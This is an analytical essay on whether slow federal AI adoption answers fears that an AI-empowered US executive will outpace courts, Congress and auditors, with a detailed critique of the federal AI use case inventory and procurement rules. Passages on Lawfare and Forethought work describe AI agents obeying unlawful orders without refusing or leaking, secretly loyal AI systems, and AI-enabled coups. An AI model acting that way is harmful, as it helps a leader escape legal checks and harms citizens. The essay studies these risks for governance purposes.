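# Does slow government adoption of AI answer the worry that executives will outpace their overseers?

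## The oversight-lag claim and the reply that governments are slow

In most democracies, courts, legislatures, auditors, the press and civil society groups oversee the executive, meaning the president or ministers and the departments and agencies under them. Oversight takes time because a court must hear both sides, an audit office must collect records, and a legislative committee must agree on what it wants to know. The executive also takes time to act, because large numbers of officials have to carry out its policies.

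Several legal scholars, most of them American, argue that artificial intelligence could upset this balance. If software drafts, decides and acts for an agency far faster than its staff can, the executive may do more than anyone can review. The oversight lag is the gap that opens when an executive's actions grow faster than others' capacity to review them. One reply, the inertia argument, is that governments adopt new technology so slowly that the lag is either far off or exaggerated. Even scholars who fear the lag accept part of this argument.

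Most of the dispute concerns the United States, where four bodies matter. Two belong to the executive and can speed up or slow down AI adoption. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the rules on how federal agencies buy and use AI, and the General Services Administration (GSA) is the government's central purchasing agency. The other two are overseers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive on behalf of Congress. Inspectors general work inside individual departments and agencies, investigate waste and abuse, and report to both Congress and the agency's head.

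### Why AI might favour the executive

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, the University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) recalls finding the federal bureaucracy very hard to govern when he was a junior lawyer in the Justice Department. No president can follow what nearly three million employees decide, and career officials can delay, misread or quietly ignore instructions. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein argues that this difficulty has limited presidents more than the Constitution has, and that AI can remove it through five mechanisms.

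American presidents gain wide powers when they declare an emergency, and courts usually defer to them. The end of a war or crisis used to limit those powers, but AI lets hostile states probe power grids, banks and water systems continually, so the threat that justifies the powers may never end. In Rozenshtein's example, an attack on infrastructure ends within 48 hours, but the surveillance the president ordered in response continues.

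Automated enforcement would change the meaning of existing law. Prosecutors and agencies choose their cases because they cannot pursue every violation, and the Supreme Court has treated that limit as a reason not to second-guess their choices. A system that detects every violation would remove the limit. Rozenshtein imagines the Department of Homeland Security using one to find every visa overstay and issue an enforcement action for each. Punishment would then exceed what Congress intended, because legislators set harsh penalties expecting officials to overlook most minor cases.

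Mass persuasion raises a different legal problem. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and until now cost has limited how much the government could say. With AI, a White House under investigation could send each citizen messages tailored to their fears, and enough of them to drown out news of the congressional hearings.

Rozenshtein describes AI in national security as a "double black box," a phrase he borrows from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Even the designers of an AI system cannot fully explain its outputs, and secrecy rules hide the system from outsiders. Speed makes oversight even harder. In his illustration, a system at US Cyber Command, the military's cyber-operations headquarters, detects a foreign probe of the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables the attacker's military networks within three minutes. An officer learns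 of it at 3:51, the president over breakfast, and congressional leaders from CNN.

The most dramatic mechanism is a "cognitive proxy" for the president, a model that learns the president's preferences from speeches, orders and social-media posts. Agencies would check their memos and recommendations against it. A president who today can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 issues could in effect hold a view on every wetlands rule and food label. Emergency powers, enforcement, persuasion and secret systems widen what a president can do, and the proxy makes them all more powerful by tightening the president's control over how officials carry out that work.

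Rozenshtein's legal case is stronger than his evidence about practice. Each mechanism builds on existing powers and doctrines, but most of his examples are hypothetical. His one real case of presidential control through AI is DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, which he said had run Meta's Llama 2 model on federal employees' replies to a mass email. Six weeks later, in conversation with Jack Goldsmith for *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he called the effort "abortive" and said that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far it had got. He also holds that today's tools are good enough for all five mechanisms, or will be within a few years, but this leaves open how soon a government could put them to work.

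*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), a research agenda published on the legal site Lawfare in May, adds the prospect of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Human subordinates sometimes refuse orders because the law protects them if they decline to break it, a later administration may prosecute them if they do break it, and they have moral commitments. Agents have none of these reasons to refuse. They would also leak less. The public learned of the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because employees spoke up, so officials may come to prefer agents for their most controversial work.

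The speed of AI agents is the factor most directly relevant to the oversight lag. An injunction, a court order to stop an unlawful action, helps only if it comes before the action is finished. If coordinated agents finish first, injured citizens must seek a remedy afterwards, which is hard to win against the federal government. Agents may also hide who is responsible, since an agent that hacks a rival politician need not reveal that it works for the state.

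Researchers disagree about how obedient such agents would be. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect developers to optimise them for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), researchers at Forethought also fear AI workforces loyal to one leader, but they do not think such loyalty is the default. They expect pressure for government systems to follow the law and ethical norms, but warn that a leader who pushes hard enough might still get a loyal system, especially in a crisis, when scrutiny would probably weaken. The Lawfare authors themselves ask whether engineers could build agents that comply automatically with court orders or report abuses to Congress. The agents' obedience therefore depends largely on design decisions that officials and developers have yet to make.

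"Governmental adoption of software is famously slow and clumsy," O'Keefe and colleagues write, and they expect it to trail the private sector for some time. They worry anyway, for four reasons. They don't attribute the delay to a lack of interest or effort, so they expect AI to reach the federal workforce eventually, under this president or another. They think existing systems already make many of the dangerous trends possible. They also think checks on the executive are already weak, and in their Lawfare agenda they cite mass firings of inspectors general and the growing difficulty of winning preliminary injunctions. Finally, they want laws and institutions in place before agencies deploy AI at scale. This last reason holds even if the delay is long, because the delay gives time to prepare.

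### The four premises of the inertia argument

Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, told Rozenshtein he was "very skeptical" that the US government has the competence to carry out such a programme, especially within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that enthusiasts forget "all the sticky frictions" and that the change might take a long time. But he defended a narrower claim, that a model to score every asylum application would be easy to build now and that a White House could tune it to be as strict or lenient as it liked. He added that even a 10 percent more powerful executive would matter a great deal, given how far presidents already overshadow Congress.

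Goldsmith's doubt is a remark at the end of an interview. To work as an answer to the oversight lag it needs four premises:

1. The lag depends on what the executive uses, whatever else exists.
2. Governments adopt new technology slowly.
3. The causes of that slowness will persist.
4. The overseers are not slower still.

Premise 1 relies on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made familiar. As a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews recent legal scholarship, summarises it, invention creates a new model, innovation turns the model into a useful tool, and diffusion is the broad social process through which people and organisations take up the tool. Most generative AI advances so far count as invention.

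Diffusion within a government has three levels: access, when staff may open a tool; use, when they work with it; and integration, when an agency builds it into how it makes or carries out decisions. The US Senate shows how large the gap between access and integration can be. According to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026), Senate staff have three chat assistants at no cost to their offices, but no agents, and the rules bar every platform from accessing Senate drives or email on its own. Rozenshtein's presidential proxy and O'Keefe's obedient agents both require integration, so a count of officials with chatbot accounts is weak evidence about either.

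Premise 1 is sound for the everyday decisions of agencies, but "the executive" can be a very small group. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) argues, against Rozenshtein, that the larger change would be a single model in the Oval Office that gathers information from the agencies instead of sending preferences down to them. Such a model would need data feeds but no government-wide rollout. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, adds that most limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not obey. He bases his claim that such a model is inevitable largely on the habits of company executives and the government's general push to use AI, which is weak evidence for inevitability.

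Top officials may already have begun using AI in a cruder way. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* covers a letter in which two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cite reports that President Trump spent hours with the chatbot Grok in December 2025 and asked it, among other things, how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Such a conversation creates no oversight lag, but agency purchasing rules don't slow it.

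Deployment across government matters even less in one case Forethought's researchers describe, where a few company executives or senior officials have exclusive access to very powerful AI. They could use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design without governments or armies deploying it. AI workforces that obey one leader, and AI systems with secret loyalties, become dangerous only after such deployment. The danger from exclusive access requires AI far beyond what existed when the researchers wrote in April 2025, but if such systems arrive, slow agencies offer little protection against the people who control them.

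Premise 2 needs a point of comparison. O'Keefe and colleagues compare governments with private firms, and that gap is widely accepted. The oversight-lag claim, however, depends on how governments compare with their overseers, and an agency five years behind the banks can still be ahead of a court. Slowness also varies by task. Mechanick (2026), in *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy*, finds the American executive slow in some areas and barely restrained in others. The Federal Trade Commission spent more than five years on a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel, and a court then threw it out over an early procedural step. By contrast, the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law under which people challenge agency decisions, does not bind the president. A 1993 ruling removed much court review of discretionary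 spending.

Mechanick writes about legal procedure, and his cases do not measure how fast agencies adopt software, but they do indicate where AI would meet the least resistance. For example, AI could help White House staff draft presidential orders or pick grants to cancel, which procedure hardly slows now.

The causes in premise 3 include purchasing rules, security approvals, old computer systems, legal risk and cautious staff. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, gives a reason to expect them to last. It argues that policymakers misunderstand how mandates and constraints work in a bureaucracy that already has conflicting ones and rewards following process. On that view, an order to speed up may fail as easily as an order to be careful. Yet in April 2025 OMB told every agency to accelerate its use of AI and remove barriers. A year later the government's inventory listed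 3,611 uses, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). Forethought's researchers suggest that these causes could also stop slowing adoption in a war, a pandemic or a spell of political instability, when a head of state might deploy AI quickly under emergency powers with little oversight.

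Premise 4 is about relative speed, and American courts already give reason to doubt it. *Trump's 'lightning speed' outpaces the courts* (2026), a New York Times report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a dispute, unrelated to AI, over the ballroom that President Trump is building in place of the White House's East Wing. A judge blocked the project, and an appeals court upheld the order about four months later, which is quick by judicial standards. Repeated pauses kept the order from taking effect, and a crew of 250 kept building 20 hours a day. At the end of August the Supreme Court let construction continue because the challengers probably lacked standing, a direct enough injury to sue, though no justice called the project lawful.

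Some of this slowness is deliberate. Samuel Bray, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defends it in the same report, arguing that people obey judgments because courts decide only real disputes between parties with a real stake. Faster research tools would not change that. Congress has more room to move. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (November 2026) reported that Democrats will control both chambers from January. The law firm expects committee chairs to make early use of hearings, subpoenas and referrals to GAO and inspectors general, and to examine the AI rules that the executive wrote on its own authority. The new majorities have the will to investigate, but it is less clear whether they have the capacity to review AI-driven decisions in volume.

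### "Distant" and "overstated"

Two conclusions can follow from the premises: that the lag is "distant", meaning it starts late, or that it is "overstated", meaning it grows slowly or stays small once it has started. If agencies do almost nothing with AI until 2035 and then integrate it everywhere in two years, the lag would be distant, but severe when it came. If agencies instead add a few systems every year from now on while auditors nearly keep pace, the lag would already be here, but minor.

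The premises support the two conclusions unequally. If premise 3 fails and the constraints give way suddenly, the lag may still start late, but it would not be overstated. If premise 4 fails and overseers stand still, "distant" is the first conclusion to fail, because even slow adoption immediately opens a gap, though a narrow one that widens over the years.

Goldsmith's three to five years is a claim about how far off the change is, but the general argument goes further. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Kapoor, puts AI's transformative effects "over decades", which would make the change gradual as well as late. He still urges policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. Rozenshtein accepts much of the claim that the effects are distant, but argues that even small additions to the power of an already dominant presidency matter a lot. The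 ballroom dispute complicates both positions, because the executive can already move faster than the courts without AI, and so "distant" can describe only what AI would add to that gap.

### Inertia as a forecast, friction as a safeguard

Many of the same writers also praise slowness. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) that "liberal democracies operate on friction", meaning officials who argue with each other, talk back to superiors and drag their feet on decisions they oppose. Rozenshtein likewise asks whether bureaucratic friction is "a feature, not a bug". These are judgements about what is worth keeping, while the inertia argument is a forecast about what will happen, and a person can hold either view without the other. Livermore values friction but doubts that it will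 last, because he expects the pressure to deploy algorithms to grow as they improve.

Not every delay protects someone. Mechanick distinguishes the core protections of the Administrative Procedure Act, which have supported most of the judicial checks on the second Trump administration, from later statutes that require extra studies and consultations. The later statutes delay agencies by years. He knows of only one case in which they stopped an alleged abuse of power during that administration, a plan to turn a warehouse into an immigrant detention centre.

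The same holds for buying software. An agency might spend six years acquiring a system that decides disability claims and then let it replace its caseworkers. The agency would count as a slow adopter throughout, but claimants would no longer have a caseworker they could persuade.

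## How government adoption of AI is counted

In April 2026 evidence appeared both for and against premise 2, that governments adopt new technology slowly. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest federal agencies had given at least one major chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, to 10,000 or more employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that nearly 60 percent of the AI projects on the government's own list had not got beyond a pilot. The two figures do not conflict, because Ueland's measures access to chatbots and Brookings' measures progress towards integration.

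### Why licences are a poor guide to use

Access is the easiest level to count, because agencies pay for licences and can add them up. Ueland's figure and the estimated licence numbers that accompany the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* both measure access. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which employs more than 400,000 people, could meet a threshold of 10,000 employees with access while most of its staff had no chatbot.

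Employees with a licence for an AI tool may never open it. In FedScoop's *Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor*, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky repeats a story from the State Department's chief information officer. The department had put its internal chatbot, StateChat, on the employee homepage, but one employee, whom a count of licences would have included, still asked whether staff had permission to use it.

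Measuring use requires asking employees what they do or studying the tools' logs. Measuring integration requires finding out where in a decision an AI system is used and how much depends on its output. The main public record relevant to integration is the use case inventory, the yearly list of AI uses that US civilian agencies must report.

### What an entry in the inventory means

An executive order by President Trump created the federal inventory of AI use cases in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the rules for the latest edition. OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. That definition covers both a tool that transcribes meetings and a system that helps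 decide who gets a benefit.

Agencies assign each entry to one of four stages: pre-deployment while they are developing or buying it, pilot while they are testing it on a limited scale, deployed once it is in operation, and retired once they stop using it. They must list retired uses for one more year, so the total includes some projects that have ended.

An AI tool can be listed as "deployed" even if no one uses it, because OMB treats a use as operational if an agency has "actively authorized or utilized" it. OMB also does not ask how many employees use a tool, how many cases it handles or how often officials follow its output. The system Rozenshtein imagines for scoring asylum applications would add one line to the inventory whether it scored ten applications or all of them.

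### Why the same year's growth is both 69 and 105 percent

Agencies listed 710 uses of AI in 2023 and 3,611 in 2025. Brookings puts the growth from 2024 to 2025 at 69 percent, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* and reports from several other outlets put it at 105 percent.

The difference lies in the 2024 total. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies as of 17 December 2024, one day after the submission deadline, and OMB said it would process updates on a rolling basis. Those agencies did not include the Department of Justice, whose *AI Inventory*, last updated in January 2025, has 241 entries. Brookings evidently worked from a later and fuller file, because it reports that five agencies' 1,103 entries made up 51.7 percent of the 2024 total, implying a total of about 2,133. Justice's entries alone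 would explain almost two thirds of the gap between the two baselines.

The 105 percent figure therefore compares the 2025 list with a 2024 list that lacked a cabinet department. The 69 percent figure is better. By that measure, growth also slowed, since the fuller 2024 total was three times that of 2023.

Counts of the reporting agencies vary too. Government Executive says that 56 agencies submitted inventories for 2025, but Brookings finds entries from only 41. The difference may come from OMB's instructions, which require an agency that uses no AI to notify OMB and allow an agency that uses only everyday commercial products to certify them on a separate form. Either agency could count as having submitted without adding anything to the main list.

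### How reporting rules move the totals

Even 69 percent overstates the growth in AI use. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, which made it the second-largest contributor to the inventory. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA had added research and development projects it had not reported before, and that the increase did not reflect a major change in strategy or actual use.

Agencies may leave basic and applied research out of their counts, but they must include research meant to build an application for their own use, and for years officials have drawn that line in different places. According to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), officials at NASA and the Department of Energy said that a clarification of the rule had lowered their totals between 2023 and 2024. NASA's jump in 2025 may therefore include some projects that the clarification had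 removed. Energy's total also rose 330 percent in 2025, to 340 uses, though FedScoop gives no cause.

The table shows how much the growth rate depends on these choices. The last two rows exclude NASA and Energy from both years, using the totals and growth rates that FedScoop reports.

| Comparison | From | To | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024, first published total | 710 | 1,757 | 147% |
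| 2023 to 2024, with late entries | 710 | about 2,133 | 200% |
| 2024 to 2025, from first published total | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| 2024 to 2025, with late entries | about 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| The same, without NASA | about 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| The same, without NASA and Energy | about 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

Leaving out Energy may be too harsh, since some of its new entries could be new work. The 2023 to 2024 figures have the same problem, and there is less information for correcting them. Justice called its 241 entries a 1,507 percent increase, which means it had listed 15 uses the year before. It attributed the increase to more rigorous data collection, with responses from all 42 of its components. A department that large is unlikely to have increased its use of AI sixteenfold in a year.

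Other rules hide growth. Since 2025 agencies have been able to report 20 common commercial uses once for the whole agency, on a separate list. These include drafting documents, summarising long reports, generating code, sorting email and unlocking a phone by facial recognition. If 50,000 employees in one department began drafting their briefings with a chatbot, the department might add one line to that list and nothing to the headline total of 3,611. The headline total is therefore least likely to include the uses that spread fastest among ordinary staff.

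Agencies also interpret the instructions differently. Officials told Brookings that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as AI uses, occasionally more than once, while others had not. Some listed the same tool separately for each office. An earlier GAO review of the fiscal year 2022 lists found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies, and two lists contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventories, told FedScoop that the 2025 increase was probably due to both better reporting and new uses, and also to NASA.

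### GAO's count of generative AI

GAO looked at a smaller group of 11 agencies and separately counted generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt. Total reported AI uses at these agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative uses rose from 32 to 282, accounting for nearly half of the net increase.

GAO did more checking than a reader of the inventory can. It searched the entries for possible generative AI and asked each agency to confirm or correct the results. VA did not answer in time, so GAO relied on its own reading of VA's entries. GAO still found duplicate entries and empty fields, and considered the data good enough only for a general overview.

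The ninefold rise covers only 11 agencies, not the whole government. GAO chose them because they had publicly reported generative AI in 2023 or 2024, so the figure leaves out agencies that reported none. The rise also started from a small base of 32 uses in 2023, all at seven of the 11 agencies.

Most of the 282 were also still plans or unfinished projects. Agencies had only documented a need and a purpose for 84 of them, and were still buying or building another 75. The remaining 123 were in testing, in operation or retired. About 61 percent of the 282 supported internal work, such as improving written communications, finding information and summarising reports, and 15 percent concerned government services. GAO's count is good evidence that agencies became interested in generative AI very quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they used it, and it includes almost no information about integration.

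### What lies under the total of 3,611

The full 2025 inventory has a similar distribution across stages. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, rebuilt from OMB's file, lists 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 in pilot, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. These add up to 3,273 of the 3,611 entries, so agencies apparently left the stage blank for the other 338. Brookings' "nearly 60 percent" is a share of the entries with a known stage, about a third of which are deployed.

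Some readers seem to have counted the blank entries as pilots or deployed uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the uses. Pilots and deployed uses total 1,480, and the difference is exactly the 338 blank entries. The Washington Examiner's estimate that about half the uses were deployed or in pilot probably has the same error, and the better figure is 41 percent.

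Brookings takes the large stock of unfinished projects as a sign of a "rapid growth phase", in which today's pilots become next year's deployed systems. The stock could also mean that agencies start many projects and finish few. The data on suppliers are consistent with both readings. Agencies' own staff and outside contractors had developed roughly equal shares of the projects that had not yet reached deployment, while contractors had taken part in 72 percent of deployed projects. Brookings suggests that agencies may be gaining skills and building more for themselves, or may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to put them into service.

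Following individual projects from one year to the next would settle the question, but several agencies, including the departments of State and Health and Human Services, leave out the identification numbers needed to do this, and a project's name can change. Wirtschafter could match only a little over 1,000 entries between the 2024 and 2025 lists.

The entries also come mostly from 13 large agencies. Large agencies, which Brookings defines as those with more than 15,000 employees, held 76 percent of the uses in 2025, up from 69 percent in 2024. They averaged 211 uses each, against 48 at midsize agencies and about five at the 11 small ones, which had 60 in total. The gap does not prove that small agencies are slower to adopt AI, because they have less to automate, and Brookings mentions differences in mission as well as in resources.

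### High-impact uses and missing safeguards

The entries closest to integration are those that agencies label high-impact, because the label applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies gave it to 445 uses in 2025, about 12 percent of the total, including 215 at VA and 114 at Justice.

Officials have considerable discretion over which AI uses they label "high-impact". The Biden administration's equivalent, "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, a lower bar than being its principal basis. Of the matched entries that had carried the older label, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of those 32, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another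 110 entries across the inventory are in a new category for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

Offices also read the rule differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the high-impact label from uses whose output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept the label on uses whose output it said was not the sole basis for a decision. Two Justice Department offices gave opposite classifications to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend.

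Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, since such systems usually inform a human who then decides. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is also more useful for assessing the oversight lag, because an auditor would want to know about the AI even if an official who approves hundreds of its recommendations a day is formally the decision-maker.

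Agencies must publish more about their deployed high-impact uses, including whether they have tested the system, assessed its effects, arranged to monitor it and given people a way to appeal. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of these uses lacked some of the required information. It counted safeguards marked "in process" as missing, which is a reasonable way to count them when the system is already in service. AI Analytics finds an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses, but this figure overstates the shortfall because OMB requires agencies to report on appeals only once a use is fully deployed.

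The gap may have narrowed since. FedScoop reported that VA had uploaded a new version of its inventory with all nine compliance fields filled in for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. VA also moved four uses out of the deployed stage, which exempted them from the requirements. An agency may make such a move because it has really withdrawn the system, but agencies choose the stages themselves and have a reason to do so with the rules in mind.

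The 2024 figures look better but also have gaps. Martorana (2025), writing as the federal chief information officer in *AI in Action*, reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of their rights- or safety-impacting uses. But the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) shows that 206 of the 227 uses in this category had received extensions of up to a year to meet the full set of safeguards. An outsider could not have confirmed from either year's inventory that most of the sensitive systems met the government's own standards.

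### What the inventory leaves out

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their uses of AI, and other agencies may omit AI that forms part of a national security system. They may also withhold a use from the public when the law allows it, though not merely to avoid embarrassment. In 2024 the Biden administration told agencies to publish combined figures for some of the uses they did not list individually. When FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) appeared that December, it was still unclear when those figures would be published.

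Brookings notes that the inventory also omits whatever DOGE did with AI, such as the email analysis that Rozenshtein cites.

These gaps are worst where the fear of an oversight lag is strongest. Rozenshtein's cyber-defence system at US Cyber Command would never appear in the inventory. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that the Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude model to help with the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, and that use would not appear either. The inventory may therefore give a fair picture of slow offices but almost no picture of fast ones. Adding a percentage to the total would not correct for this, because the missing uses may be few but have large effects.

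### Surveys and the comparison with private employers

Surveys can capture what licences and inventories miss, because employees can say whether they use a tool and, if they don't, why. The United States has little of this evidence for its federal workforce, and changes to the main survey may not help. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used to run one annual survey of federal employees. According to Tsipursky, agencies must run their own from 2026, and OPM has proposed cutting the questions they all share from 16 to 10. None of the ten is directly about AI. An agency that wants to add its own questions would need separate clearance from the Office of Management and Budget.

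Tsipursky advises organisations on AI adoption and sells a book on the subject, so he has an interest in more such surveys, but his account of the questions does not depend on that interest. Without a common question, agencies' surveys will be hard to compare with each other or with anything outside government.

Surveys of officials who have enrolled in AI training would not fill the gap. People who choose such a course are probably more interested in AI than colleagues who don't, and some will have signed up because they already use it. Many of them could be using AI even if few people across their agencies are.

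On the private side, Tsipursky cites a Federal Reserve survey released in May, in which 25 percent of employed Americans had used generative AI at work in the previous month. The Federal Reserve counted workers who had used a tool, while Ueland counted agencies that had provided one, and the inventory is a list of projects. Comparing the survey with Ueland's chatbot figure therefore doesn't show that the government is ahead, and comparing it with the inventory doesn't show that the government is behind.

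A fair comparison would ask public and private employees in similar jobs the same question about the same month. The 25 percent figure for private employees covers cooks, drivers and builders, while a large share of federal employees work at desks with documents, where chatbots are most useful. If federal employees also reported 25 percent, they would probably still be behind private employees who do comparable work. Until someone runs such a survey, the view of O'Keefe and his co-authors that government trails the private sector rests on general experience with software, which is a sensible starting point but does not measure AI adoption.

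### How far the counts bear out premise 2

If adoption is measured by access, the premise that government is slow already looks wrong at the large agencies. Chatbots of this kind reached the public in late 2022, and about three years later most of those agencies had issued one to thousands of staff. The premise looks more plausible if adoption is measured by integration, since only 1,040 entries were deployed at the time of the 2025 inventory and many of those support science or office work. But private firms publish no comparable inventory, so nobody can say whether 1,040 is low for an organisation of this size.

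Agencies must tell OMB the date on which each AI use became operational or its pilot began. These dates are better than the yearly totals for judging speed, because an analyst could count them within a single edition and avoid comparing lists compiled under different rules. The count would still exaggerate growth somewhat, because agencies drop retired uses after a year, making earlier years look emptier than they were. It would also stop at the date of the inventory. Agencies had to publish the 2025 edition by late January 2026, after a government shutdown delayed it, and OMB last updated the combined file in April.

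Even with better dates, the entries would still differ in importance. At HHS, the Administration for Children and Families lists two tools that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the president's executive orders against diversity programmes. Two entries out of 3,611 barely affect a growth rate, but these tools come closer to Rozenshtein's presidential proxy than thousands of chatbot accounts do. Ueland has suggested using AI more widely to check policy documents, to keep agencies in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent". If every large agency adopted one such tool, the inventory would grow by only 13 entries.

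## Purchasing rules, security authorization and old computer systems

Federal procedure is one likely reason so many AI projects in the 2025 inventory had not got past the pilot stage. Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI tool that reads disability claims, looks up each claimant's record and recommends a decision. Under the ordinary rules, the agency must request the money, buy the tool, make sure the vendor's cloud service has government-wide security approval, authorize the system itself, get clearance for any new questions it asks the public, and connect the tool to its databases. Congress and the White House created most of these steps before generative AI existed, for software that changed little from one review to the next.

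### The budget request

According to Brookings, federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. The agency, OMB and then Congress all need time to compare requests, and Congress could not control spending if it saw the plans only after the agency had spent the money. An agency that includes the claims tool in its plans in April 2027 can spend the money in October 2028 at the earliest, and later if Congress is late with its spending bills.

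Officials must therefore estimate in April 2027 what an AI tool will do and cost at the end of 2028. Planning for fiscal year 2027 began around April 2025, four months before GSA reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Budget officers could not have known the terms that April. Prices can also far exceed what anyone planned for. Proposals for targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees alone. The Army rejected them and is looking for a cheaper way to license the software.

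An agency can skip the budget request if its current IT budget has room for the tool, but about 80 percent of federal IT spending goes to running and maintaining existing systems.

In December 2017 Congress created another route, the Technology Modernization Fund, which lets agencies draw money outside the yearly budget cycle and repay it later. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found that the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. The government spends more than $100 billion on IT every year, so seven years of the fund's investments equal about 1 percent of one year's spending. A small share of the fund's money has gone to AI projects, which Brookings puts at $51 million, including $18.2 million for the State Department to use generative AI in diplomacy.

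The fund's terms also suit some projects better than others. Applicants must submit detailed cost estimates and multiyear plans, which is hard for a technology whose price and abilities are changing. They normally start repaying within a year and finish within five, and since May 2025 GSA has given priority to projects that will repay in full. Agencies may repay out of savings, but 37 of the 68 projects never expected any. By June 2025 the others had saved $13.5 million of the $1.06 billion they expected. GAO does not treat this as a failure, because nearly all the savings were due in 2027 or later, but VA has since cut its forecast for one project from $210 million to $35 million. The fund's authority to make new investments was due to expire at the end of September 2026, and Congress had let it lapse once before, for two months.

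### The purchase

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 normally requires agencies to let any qualified company make an offer, which protects taxpayers from inflated prices and favouritism by officials. Before signing a contract, an agency must define what it needs, research the market, invite and evaluate offers, and obtain internal approvals.

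Senior leaders at VA told GAO that awarding such a contract can take two years, including up to a year for approval. At that pace, they said, agencies are no longer buying innovation. They also said that market research and contract approval make it hard for many agencies to move from pilot to production. If they are right, some of the unfinished projects in the inventory are working prototypes waiting for a contract.

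Buyers also have to describe an AI tool before they know what it can do. Officials at Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, said that the traditional five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI, because a model needs testing and adjustment for as long as it is in service. A GSA official compared the market to search engines in the early 2000s and warned against committing to the next AltaVista. An agency that spends two years comparing products may end up buying one that has fallen behind.

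Agencies can save time by ordering from an existing contract. GSA runs a catalogue of approved vendors with negotiated prices, and agencies can order from it without running a new competition. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool that helped communities write plans for reducing disaster damage, because a new contract would have missed the programme's deadlines. But the existing contract limited the terms FEMA could add, and the agency could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

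Agencies also need staff to carry out the rules, so workforce cuts can lengthen the delay. FedScoop reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told GAO the recent loss of experienced IT buyers had held up procurement for its paper-return systems. As a result, the system for individual paper returns was unavailable for the first six weeks of 2026. The IRS's IT department has shrunk by 42 percent since the second Trump administration began.

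### GAO's study of AI purchasing

GAO based its April 2026 findings on 13 AI purchases: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at VA and two at GSA. Its auditors read 44 contracts and other agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They also spoke to the Commerce Department, whose standards institute, NIST, tests AI systems.

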